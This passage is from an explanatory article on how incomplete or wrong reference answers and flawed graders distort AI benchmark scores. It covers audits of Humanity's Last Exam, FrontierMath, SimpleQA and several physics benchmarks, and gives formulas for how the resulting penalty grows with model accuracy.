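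Longer texts can't be expected to match a reference exactly, so a valid answer missing from the references gets a lower similarity score instead of being rejected. One way to detect this is to have another person do the same task and score their answer as if it came from a model. If it scores badly, the metric is penalising valid variation.

Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, did this for a task in which a system reads a passage and writes a question that has a given answer. They had people write new questions for 748 passages and scored them against the original human questions. The new human questions had a BLEU score of 12.8 out of 100, while a small language model scored 19.5. When the annotators saw words from the original question and had to use them, their score rose to 27.4. In a second dataset, statements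 that reused the reference's words but were not questions scored higher than the new human questions on all five reference-based metrics.

Summaries vary just as much. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored human summaries of the same document against each other in three datasets. They averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On a related metric that counts single shared words, the best and worst human summaries of the same news article differed by about 35 points on average, while the outputs of different summarisation systems differed by less than 20.

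Casola and colleagues also drew references at random from the human summaries, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per document, rankings by BLEU or ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to the next, so the choice of reference could change which system ranked first. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings.

Image captions show how gaps in the references can distort a ranking even when a metric often picks the better text. Even a detailed caption leaves out most of what is in the picture, and two careful writers will leave out different things. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 human votes between pairs of detailed captions, written by 14 models and by people. The best models, including GPT-4o, matched or surpassed the human writers, who sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o mentioned.

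Cheng and colleagues then replaced the human votes with the verdicts of various metrics:

| Metric | Sees the human caption? | Agreement with human votes | Correlation with human ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr (weighted n-gram overlap) | yes | 38% | −0.28 |
| BLEU | yes | 47% | 0.42 |
| METEOR (word overlap with synonyms) | yes | 58% | 0.79 |
| Longer caption wins | no | 59% | 0.71 |
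| GPT-4o as judge | no | 63% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge | yes | 63% | 0.94 |

Two human annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time, so METEOR and GPT-4o look fairly close on individual pairs, but their mistakes follow different patterns. For each model, Cheng and colleagues subtracted its win rate under human votes from its win rate under the metric. METEOR overrated or underrated a model by 8.2 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o by 4.4. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a metric that consistently overrates the same models will rank them too high however many captions it scores.

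Gaps in the references can't explain all of these errors. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image and uses no reference, had a correlation of −0.57 with the human ranking, worse than any of the reference-based metrics.

### Absent is not the same as contradicted

Evaluators often make a related mistake when they check for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a model. They compare the model's answer with a short reference and label anything the reference doesn't support as a hallucination. In the tides example, they would label "and the Sun" a hallucination.

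*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards for judging answers. An answer is faithful to the reference if the reference supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if none of its claims contradict the reference and none of its specific claims are false. Wrong answers, and correct answers with a false addition, fail both standards. A correct answer that adds a true claim missing from the reference fails only on faithfulness.

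To measure how often this matters, Valjakka and colleagues had a person check 900 answers from three small language models, using outside sources where the reference did not settle the matter. The person judged 499 of the answers free of hallucination. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and largely agreed. LLM judges then labelled the same answers twice, prompted first to assess faithfulness to the reference and separately to assess factual correctness.

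| Judge and prompt | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

GPT-5.4 accepted 24% of the correct answers under the faithfulness prompt and 85% under the factual prompt, although the answers and references were the same. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, apparently because it judged whether answers were true even under the faithfulness prompt. But both judges missed more hallucinations under the factual prompt. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller judge, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in one model's answers under that prompt. Evaluators should therefore test a new prompt on human-labelled answers before relying on it.

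The researchers also tested directly whether extra detail caused the false alarms by removing it from a set of answers. The share of correct answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the extra detail had caused more than half of the false alarms.

Faithfulness to the source is the right standard for some tasks, such as summarization, where even a true addition may be unwelcome. For questions about the world, though, a judge's instructions should state that information missing from the reference is an error only if it is false.

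### Estimating coverage

Evaluators can estimate c for their own test by checking a sample of the candidates that the grader rejected:

1. Run the model and the grader as usual, and draw a random sample of the rejected candidates.
2. Give qualified people the question and the candidate without the reference, and ask whether the candidate is a valid answer. Let them look things up.
3. Have a second person judge part of the sample independently.
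4. Show them the reference, and have them record whether each valid candidate failed because of an incomplete reference, a wrong reference or a grader error.
5. Check a smaller sample of accepted candidates, because the calculation below assumes that these are correct.

If m is measured accuracy and s is the share of sampled rejections that turn out to be valid, then

true accuracy = m + (1 − m) × s

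c = m / [m + (1 − m) × s]

Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and people find that 30 of 100 sampled rejections are valid. Then s is 0.30, true accuracy is 72%, and c is 0.6 / 0.72, or 0.83. The sample is small, so the evaluator should also report an interval. The 95% Wilson interval for s runs from 0.22 to 0.40, which puts true accuracy between 69% and 76% and c between 0.79 and 0.87. Sampling 400 rejections instead of 100 would roughly halve the width of these intervals.

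This c includes every reason for rejecting a valid answer. To measure the effect of incomplete references alone, the evaluator should count only the rejections that people attribute to them. The estimate also applies to only one model. Evaluators should sample each model's rejections before comparing two models, because the grammar studies found very different coverage for cautious and adventurous output.

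Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, ran this check on a version of GPT-4o trained to correct learners' English. Two other language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared GPT-4o's correction with the reference in the 1,730 cases where they differed. The two models agreed in 64% of cases, and two people who did not know which correction was GPT-4o's settled the rest. GPT-4o's correction was better in 35.6% of cases, equally valid in 38.2% and worse in 26.2%.

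At least 74% of the supposed errors were therefore valid. The true share may be higher, because a correction can be worse than the reference and still be acceptable. With 1,730 cases, sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Mistakes by the judges are a bigger concern, because these language models agreed with human experts only 82% of the time.

In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues go further and have language models judge each edit for grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. Language models can check far more rejections than people can, but their mistakes directly affect the estimate of c. Evaluators who use them should have people recheck a random sample of the verdicts, including those on which the models agree.

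## Checking whether the references are factually wrong

Evaluators can deal with an incomplete reference by adding answers to it or by grading more leniently. Neither helps when the reference is wrong, because the correct answer then contradicts it. Someone has to work out the correct answer and compare it with the reference, which can take an expert hours per question on a hard test.

### How wrong answers get into a key

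Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was meant to contain questions that models could not answer, but the selection process let in wrong reference answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions, each with a reference answer and a rationale explaining how to reach it. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed.

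A model "failed" if it disagreed with the contributor's own answer. Questions with wrong keys therefore passed easily, because models that answered them correctly appeared to fail. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, unless a model happens to make the contributor's mistake. Wrong keys have gone from 5% of the questions to 21%. In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong and the models solve a share a of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

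e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Stronger models make this worse. If they solve 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions that survive the filter have wrong answer keys. The real filter was about as strict as the one in the 80% example, since more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions.

Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions to a public set of 2,500 and a private set, but they mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, told reviewers they did not have to verify a rationale if this would take more than five minutes. The organisers relied on the public to report errors the reviewers had missed, through a later bug bounty.

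Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, found a clear example of a wrong key in a question about speculative decoding. This technique speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose each token and a target model accept or reject it. The target model accepts a proposed token t with probability

min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The reference answer was "less than 1" because its author had reasoned that graphics chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently, but the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. Until Zhai and colleagues corrected the key, any model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. The mistake may even have helped the question get into the exam, since a model that answered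 1 was counted as stumped.

Most of the faulty answers that Zhai and colleagues repaired were incorrect rather than vague, incomplete or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up 71% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. One medical answer key placed the cause of a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the eye muscles, in the reticular formation. The right answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

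### How to audit a key

An evaluator who wants to check an answer key can proceed as follows:

1. Check every question if the goal is a clean test, or a random sample if the goal is an error rate. Statistical methods can pick out suspicious questions, but the error rate among those says little about the rest.
2. Have an expert solve each question without seeing the key, using whatever literature or software the subject requires.
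3. Show the expert the reference and its rationale, and have them explain any mismatch.
4. Send each mismatch to a second expert, and let the question's author reply.
5. Have someone who took no part in the earlier steps decide whether to keep the question, repair it, drop it or label it unresolved.
6. Publish the result as a new version that lists every change.

Experts take longest when they solve each question without the answer key. They work faster if they see the key first, but a plausible rationale can then persuade them that a wrong answer is right. Zhai and colleagues compromised by showing the key to their human reviewers and having several models attempt each question eight times without it. If strong models consistently missed the reference answer, the experts checked it again. They did not treat agreement between the models as proof that the models were right.

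Their audit of Humanity's Last Exam is the most elaborate so far. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and rationale separately, then internal experts made the final decision, accepting 668 of the 2,500 questions as written. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty questions without changing what they test. Internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the auditors lacked.

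How often the auditors could reach a verdict depended largely on the subject. Among the mathematics questions they did not accept at first, they judged 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. An evaluator should report scores on questions with uncertain answers separately, because a score against an unverified answer is weak evidence about the model.

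### How many keys are wrong

Two groups of auditors found very different error rates in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited these questions after noticing errors while testing its agents. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with the reference answers to 29% of the text-only questions (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis.

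One disputed question was how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The reference answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that staff should use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found online slides that could mislead readers into the one-hour answer, and noted that AI search tools often repeat that answer. A model can therefore earn the mark by finding the same misleading source as the question's author.

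The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had audited the exam before releasing it. They recruited students from top US universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions. Whenever a student flagged an error, the students, organisers and question authors discussed it until they agreed. After two rounds, with repairs in between, the organisers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. In response to FutureHouse, they had experts review biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated a rate of about 18% for those subjects.

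Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for flagging a question. When the organisers counted every question that a single expert objected to, their rate rose from 18% to 25%. This accounts for seven of the 11 points, and the remaining four are close to FutureHouse's margin of error.

The organisers have a good argument for using several reviewers. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed the answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot check. But the discussions included the question's author, who had a reason to defend it. FutureHouse may have flagged some sound answers, and the organisers may have dismissed some real errors. Even the lower error rate is high enough to matter when two models differ by only a few points.

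The two sides also disagree about what makes an answer correct. One multiple-choice question was about what adult snakeflies "have been recorded" feeding on. The reference answer was nectar, and its author ruled out several other options because they named species from New Zealand, where no snakeflies live. FutureHouse found no record of snakeflies eating nectar. The organisers say that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers were wrong to look for a source to support it. That defence is reasonable in general but weak here, because the question is explicitly about records.

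The estimated error rate for FrontierMath rose as checking became more thorough. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the test from original, peer-reviewed mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. After mathematicians reviewed a random sample a second time, Epoch AI reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* conservatively assumed a rate of 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), came out on June 12 and addressed errors in 42% of problems.

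The final figure may include less serious faults. But the AI-assisted review had already flagged fatal ones at several times the early rate of 1 in 20, and Epoch AI believed most of those flags were valid. The human reviewers had probably missed many errors, which is easy to do when a problem takes days to solve.

The underestimate also affected conclusions about the models. Epoch had used the 10% figure to estimate that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for current models. If more of the unsolved problems were faulty, fewer were too hard for the models.

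### Repairing or dropping bad questions

Epoch corrected 135 of the 147 faulty problems in the original 350-problem test and removed the other 12. It removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in the hardest tier, but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

Repair keeps the range of topics and the difficulty roughly the same, but each repair can introduce a new mistake. Dropping a question avoids that risk but changes the test. *SimpleQA Verified* shows how much dropping questions can affect a score. To make it, Google researchers cut OpenAI's 4,326 short factual questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons unrelated to errors. For example, 119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

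The researchers then used AI models with web search, along with the sources listed for each question, to look for conflicting evidence. If a question was ambiguous or its sources pointed to different answers, they corrected the answer where they could and otherwise removed the question. They also removed numerical questions whose sources did not agree with the reference to within 5%. The table shows how the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

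| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking for conflicting sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After checking non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After checking numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing questions that leading models all solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The checks and the acceptable ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. The researchers then removed 73 easy questions to make the test harder again, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. The model had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so anyone comparing only the first and last scores would think the repairs had made almost no difference.

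The researchers dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions (12%) because their answers were unclear or conflicting. This is not an error rate for the original SimpleQA, because the researchers had preferred to keep questions that three leading models got wrong when they removed duplicates and balanced the topics. Like the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, that preference makes questions with wrong reference answers more likely to be kept.

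### How repairs changed scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after repairing them. This table gives the percentage of answers marked correct, averaged over five attempts. "Repaired questions" are those whose wording or reference answer changed. They exclude questions where only the rationale changed, because that can't affect a score.

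| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
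| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. The overall ranking stayed the same, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max had been tied before the repairs. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, so a test with more wrong answer keys could have ranked the leading models in the wrong order.

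For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam was 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. If scores on the other questions did not change, about a quarter of the text-only questions had new wording or a new answer. This share is well below the 46% of the full exam that Zhai and colleagues revised in some way, but higher than the share of wrong answer keys, because it includes questions where only the wording or notation was wrong. In computer science, formatting errors made up 95% of the faults in question wording.

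Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. The exam requires each model to state how confident it is in its answer, and calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. A correct answer given with 95% confidence adds to this error if it is marked wrong. On the questions that were repaired, calibration error fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 70 to 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

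Zhai and colleagues propose using model confidence to find faulty questions, but they tested this only on questions with faulty wording. After they repaired the wording, average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points across models, while confidence across the whole exam barely changed. Low confidence may therefore be a weak sign that a question is unclear. It is unlikely to reveal that a clear question has a wrong answer key, because the model can still be confident in its answer. In the speculative decoding question, a model that has learned the formula should give the rate as 1 with high confidence. High confidence in an answer that the grader rejects would be a more useful sign of a wrong key, though Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

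### Answers that change with new evidence

Some reference answers are correct when experts write them but become wrong later, for example when a new study overturns a medical answer or a professional body revises its rules. An auditor who checks these answers against current literature would then find errors that the experts did not make.

Few of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam seem to come from questions that accepted theory had invalidated. Zhai and colleagues had a separate category for these, and it was not the most common fault in any subject. They attribute most of the faults to wrong answers, imprecise wording and notation.

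Adding a date to a question helps only if the answer was true on that date. One exam question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. FutureHouse blames such trick questions on the incentive to write questions that models get wrong.

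Evaluators can handle correct answers that change over time by recording each answer's date and source and rechecking the answers most likely to change. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI plan a regularly updated version of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Rolling. Each update makes new scores less comparable with old ones, so evaluators should rerun earlier models or report the version with every score.

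### When models help to audit their own test

Models can check thousands of questions that experts have no time for, but they may also bias the answer key towards their own answers, even if the experts never make a mistake. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 60 wrong reference answers. On 50 of these questions the model is right and loses the mark, and on the other 10 it gives the same wrong answer as the key and earns the mark. If experts review only the questions on which the model disagrees with the key, they will fix the 50 errors and miss the other 10. The model's score will rise by five percentage points, whereas a full audit would have raised it by four.

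Such an audit would miss errors like the one in the ampule question, because a model that finds the misleading slides gives the same wrong answer as the key. Ansari and colleagues' physics audit has the same limitation, since it examined only answers that graders had marked wrong. To find these errors, experts must also check a random sample of the questions that models appear to get right.

Models can agree on a wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study of the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found wrong keys in 63 of 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61. The models' agreement was therefore a strong reason to check the key,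 but automatically replacing the key with their shared answer would have introduced new errors.

The repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam show how hard this bias is to detect. Every model in the table scored higher on them than on the revised exam as a whole, and the weakest model had the largest difference. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. The submission filter could explain this, because it removed easy questions with correct keys but let through easy questions with wrong ones. The repair process could also explain it. Zhai and colleagues gave earlier model responses to the language models that proposed corrections, and these proposals may have influenced the experts. Because both explanations predict the same scores, separating them would require new experts to solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any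 model's answer.

Auditors may also have a commercial interest in the result. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and produced *HLE-Verified*. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, slightly less than the average of 9.0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other models on both the original SimpleQA and Google's revised version, so the revision did not create its lead. Neither result suggests that the auditors favoured their own company's models.

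Such checks are harder for FrontierMath. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of the test, and only 12 of the problems are public. Keeping the rest private stops models from learning the answers in training, but most outsiders then cannot verify the corrections. Epoch could let independent mathematicians solve a random sample of the corrected problems under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often they reach the new answer.

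## Calculating the penalty and testing whether it grows with capability

A wrong reference lowers a model's score only when the model answers the question correctly. A weak model seldom does, so it loses few marks this way, while a model that answers almost everything correctly loses a mark on almost every question with a wrong reference. The penalty should therefore grow as models improve, unless they also become more likely to repeat the mistakes in the references.

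### A formula for the loss

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong reference, and let a be the model's true accuracy, which for now is the same on these questions as on the rest. On a question with a wrong reference, the model earns the mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Let g be the share of these questions on which it does so. If the grader itself makes no mistakes, the model earns (1 − e)a from questions with correct references and eg from questions with wrong ones:

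measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + eg

The loss is the difference between true and measured accuracy:

loss = a − (1 − e)a − eg = e(a − g)

The grader rejects a correct answer on a fraction ea of questions. Dividing ea by the fraction of answers the grader rejects gives the fraction of the model's apparent errors that are correct answers. In this table, 10% of references are wrong and the model repeats 2% of those (e = 0.10, g = 0.02).

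| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Loss (points) | Apparent errors that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.2% | 2.8 | 4% |
| 60% | 54.2% | 5.8 | 13% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 29% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 9.3 | 66% |

Nearly all of the 30% model's rejected answers are wrong, but two out of three of the 95% model's are right.

Wrong references also make progress look smaller near the top of the scale. A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy halves its true error rate, but its measured error rate falls only from 18.8% to 14.3%. A perfect model never repeats a wrong reference, so it scores 1 − e, or 90% here. On FrontierMath, where the corrected version addressed errors in 42% of problems, a perfect model would have scored only 58% if all those errors had been wrong answers in the key. A score above 1 − e is suspicious because a model can reach it only by repeating some wrong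 references, perhaps because the answer key was in its training data.

If g stays constant, every extra point of true accuracy adds e points to the loss. If g rises more slowly than accuracy, the loss still grows. If g rises faster, the loss shrinks, and once g exceeds a, wrong references raise the model's score.

True accuracy may also differ between questions with correct references and those with wrong ones. If it is a_f on questions with wrong references, the loss is e(a_f − g), because the model loses nothing on the others. Incomplete references and grader errors add to this loss. If the grader accepts only a share c of correct answers to questions with correct references, the added loss is (1 − e)a(1 − c), which also grows with accuracy when c is constant. But c can vary between models, as it did in the grammar studies, where fixed references penalised GPT-4 more than supervised systems.

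### When the ranking reverses

Suppose model A is more accurate than model B. If both repeat wrong references equally often, A still scores higher, although its lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − e. B overtakes A when

e(g_B − g_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B)

The left side is the extra credit B gets for repeating wrong references, and the right side is A's lead on the other questions.

For example, suppose 30% of the references are wrong, A is 90% accurate and B is 85% accurate. A never repeats a wrong reference, while B repeats 15% of them. A leads by 3.5 points on the questions with correct references, but B gains 4.5 points on those with wrong references, so A scores 63% and B scores 64%.

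This is an extreme case, because B gives the reference's wrong answer every time it makes a mistake on those questions. A model can't repeat wrong references more often than it is wrong, so if it is equally accurate on all questions, g can't exceed 1 − a. With 10% of references wrong, B would need a g above 0.45 to overtake A, but its maximum is 0.15. At that rate of reference errors, a model with 85% accuracy can overtake only models that are less than 1.7 points better.

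A high g is also unlikely to arise by chance on free-text questions, because they usually have many possible wrong answers. A model that often gives the same wrong answer as the reference probably shares a source with it, such as the misleading slides behind the ampule question in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Before and after scores in physics

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues reports scores for models of very different strength, both before and after correction. Three of its benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three, which are HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level problems). Every question was text-only and meant to have one definite final answer.

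The auditors assigned 308 cases to a cause. "Benchmark error" covers both faulty references and faulty questions.

| Benchmark | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

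Only 6% of the cases were model errors, but that figure combines two review procedures. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the auditors reviewed every question in their sample, including those the model may have answered correctly. For the other four benchmarks, they reviewed only the 250 questions on which the grader had rejected answers from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. They found the model at fault in 12 (5%).

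The physics PhD students who reviewed those 250 questions also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have influenced them. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of those 56, they differed only on whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. Even if the model had been at fault in all of the other 22, model errors would make up at most 14% of the 250.

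A "benchmark error" label does not show whether the model was right, so the reviewers confirmed a correct answer only for the 95 questions (38%) with a grader error.

The auditors then corrected or removed the faulty questions and tested the models again. The table gives the average percentage correct on the three expert-written benchmarks before and after these changes, with the gain in brackets.

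| Model | HLE-Physics | CritPt | CMT-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3 → 38.8 (+14.5) | 5.4 → 28.2 (+22.8) | 27.5 → 54.6 (+27.1) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8 → 51.1 (+19.3) | 15.4 → 40.3 (+24.9) | 45.0 → 60.7 (+15.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0 → 64.9 (+23.9) | 17.7 → 54.6 (+36.9) | 50.5 → 78.1 (+27.6) |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 → 72.8 (+25.8) | 23.4 → 66.7 (+43.2) | 61.5 → 84.2 (+22.7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 → 75.7 (+28.6) | 28.6 → 78.2 (+49.7) | 53.5 → 85.2 (+31.7) |
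| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3 → 78.7 (+31.4) | 32.3 → 87.5 (+55.2) | 61.0 → 87.2 (+26.2) |

On HLE-Physics and CritPt, stronger models gained more. The formula predicts this pattern, but it has other explanations on both benchmarks. CMT-Benchmark, which had the most consistent procedure, shows no clear trend.

### Why the HLE-Physics trend is weak evidence

The auditors dropped 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions instead of repairing the faulty ones, and tested the models on the remaining 116. If a model had got every dropped question wrong, removing them would multiply its score by 202/116, or 1.74. GPT-5.6-Sol's score would rise from 47.3% to 82.3%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 24.3% to 42.2%. Their actual new scores were 78.7% and 38.8%. For all six models, the score calculated this way is 3 to 9 points above the actual new score, so dropping the questions is enough to explain the gains.

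It also explains why stronger models gained more, since multiplying a higher score by 1.74 adds more points. The scores would follow this pattern if the dropped questions had wrong references that the models rarely repeated, or if the questions were sound but too hard for the models.

GPT-5.6-Sol's true accuracy on the original 202 questions could therefore be anywhere from 45% (if it was wrong on every dropped question) to 88% (if it was right on all of them). Questions without a single correct answer would complicate this calculation.

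Ansari and colleagues reply that in many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong, so the dropped questions are not simply ones the model fails. One of their examples asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the reference was −√2. The model had answered 2 − √2, which the reviewer confirmed. Such examples show that the penalty is real, but not how large it is. The auditors could measure it by writing correct references for as many of the 86 questions as possible and rescoring the models' original answers.

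The way they selected questions may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol. They reviewed an HLE-Physics question only if that model had failed it on every one of up to five attempts. This is an efficient way to find errors, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. People who relabelled the photographs found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among photographs where all 66 tested classifiers disagreed with the original label.

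But because GPT-5.6-Sol did the screening, nearly all the dropped questions were ones on which it had earned no marks. Other models lost some questions on which they had earned marks. If each model's score on the 116 remaining questions was the same in both tests, GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the old reference on about 5% of the dropped questions and Kimi K3 on about 12%. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 scored within 0.3 points of one another before the audit and up to 5.8 points apart afterwards, and some of that gap may come from which questions were dropped.

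### What changed in the other benchmarks

The old and new CritPt scores come from different evaluations. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, produced the old scores on all 70 problems, with five attempts at each. Ansari and colleagues had experts for only 56 of the problems and kept 54. They allowed four attempts at each and used their own grading process. They had no access to the official references, so the auditors solved the problems themselves.

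Before the auditors repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems, compared with the 32.3% Artificial Analysis reported on all 70. The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all 14 missing problems. Much of the difference must therefore come from the grading, the new references or the way the model was run. The later repairs and exclusions added only 4.9 points. The official references may contain errors, but we can't tell from these scores how many.

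Anthropic also had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. This supports the finding that leading models can solve most of these problems once the questions are clear, but it provides little evidence about whether wrong references penalise stronger models more.

On the expert-written benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash could use tools, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B could not. A trend across these six models could therefore reflect differences in tool access as well as ability.

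CMT-Benchmark avoids several of these problems. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and used the same grader before and after. With errors in 30 of the 50 questions and a constant g, the formula predicts that GPT-5.6-Sol would gain about 20 points more than Qwen3.8-27B, but it gained 0.9 points less.

This result does not refute the formula. Each question is worth two points, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could hide a trend. Repairs could also change the question itself. For example, one specified that the magnet was one-dimensional, because the field strength at which it changes phase depends on the number of dimensions. The formula covers only the effect of correcting the reference, but clearer questions may help a weak model as much as a strong one.

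The clearest result from the public-source benchmarks is that a grader can make one of two similarly able models look much weaker. PHYBench's rule-based grader gave GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%. After the auditors removed 13 of the 100 questions and changed the grader, the two models scored 90.2% and 89.9%. Removing the questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score only to about 30%, so most of its gain came from the new grader. The old grader had rejected far more of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

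### Rescoring the same answers

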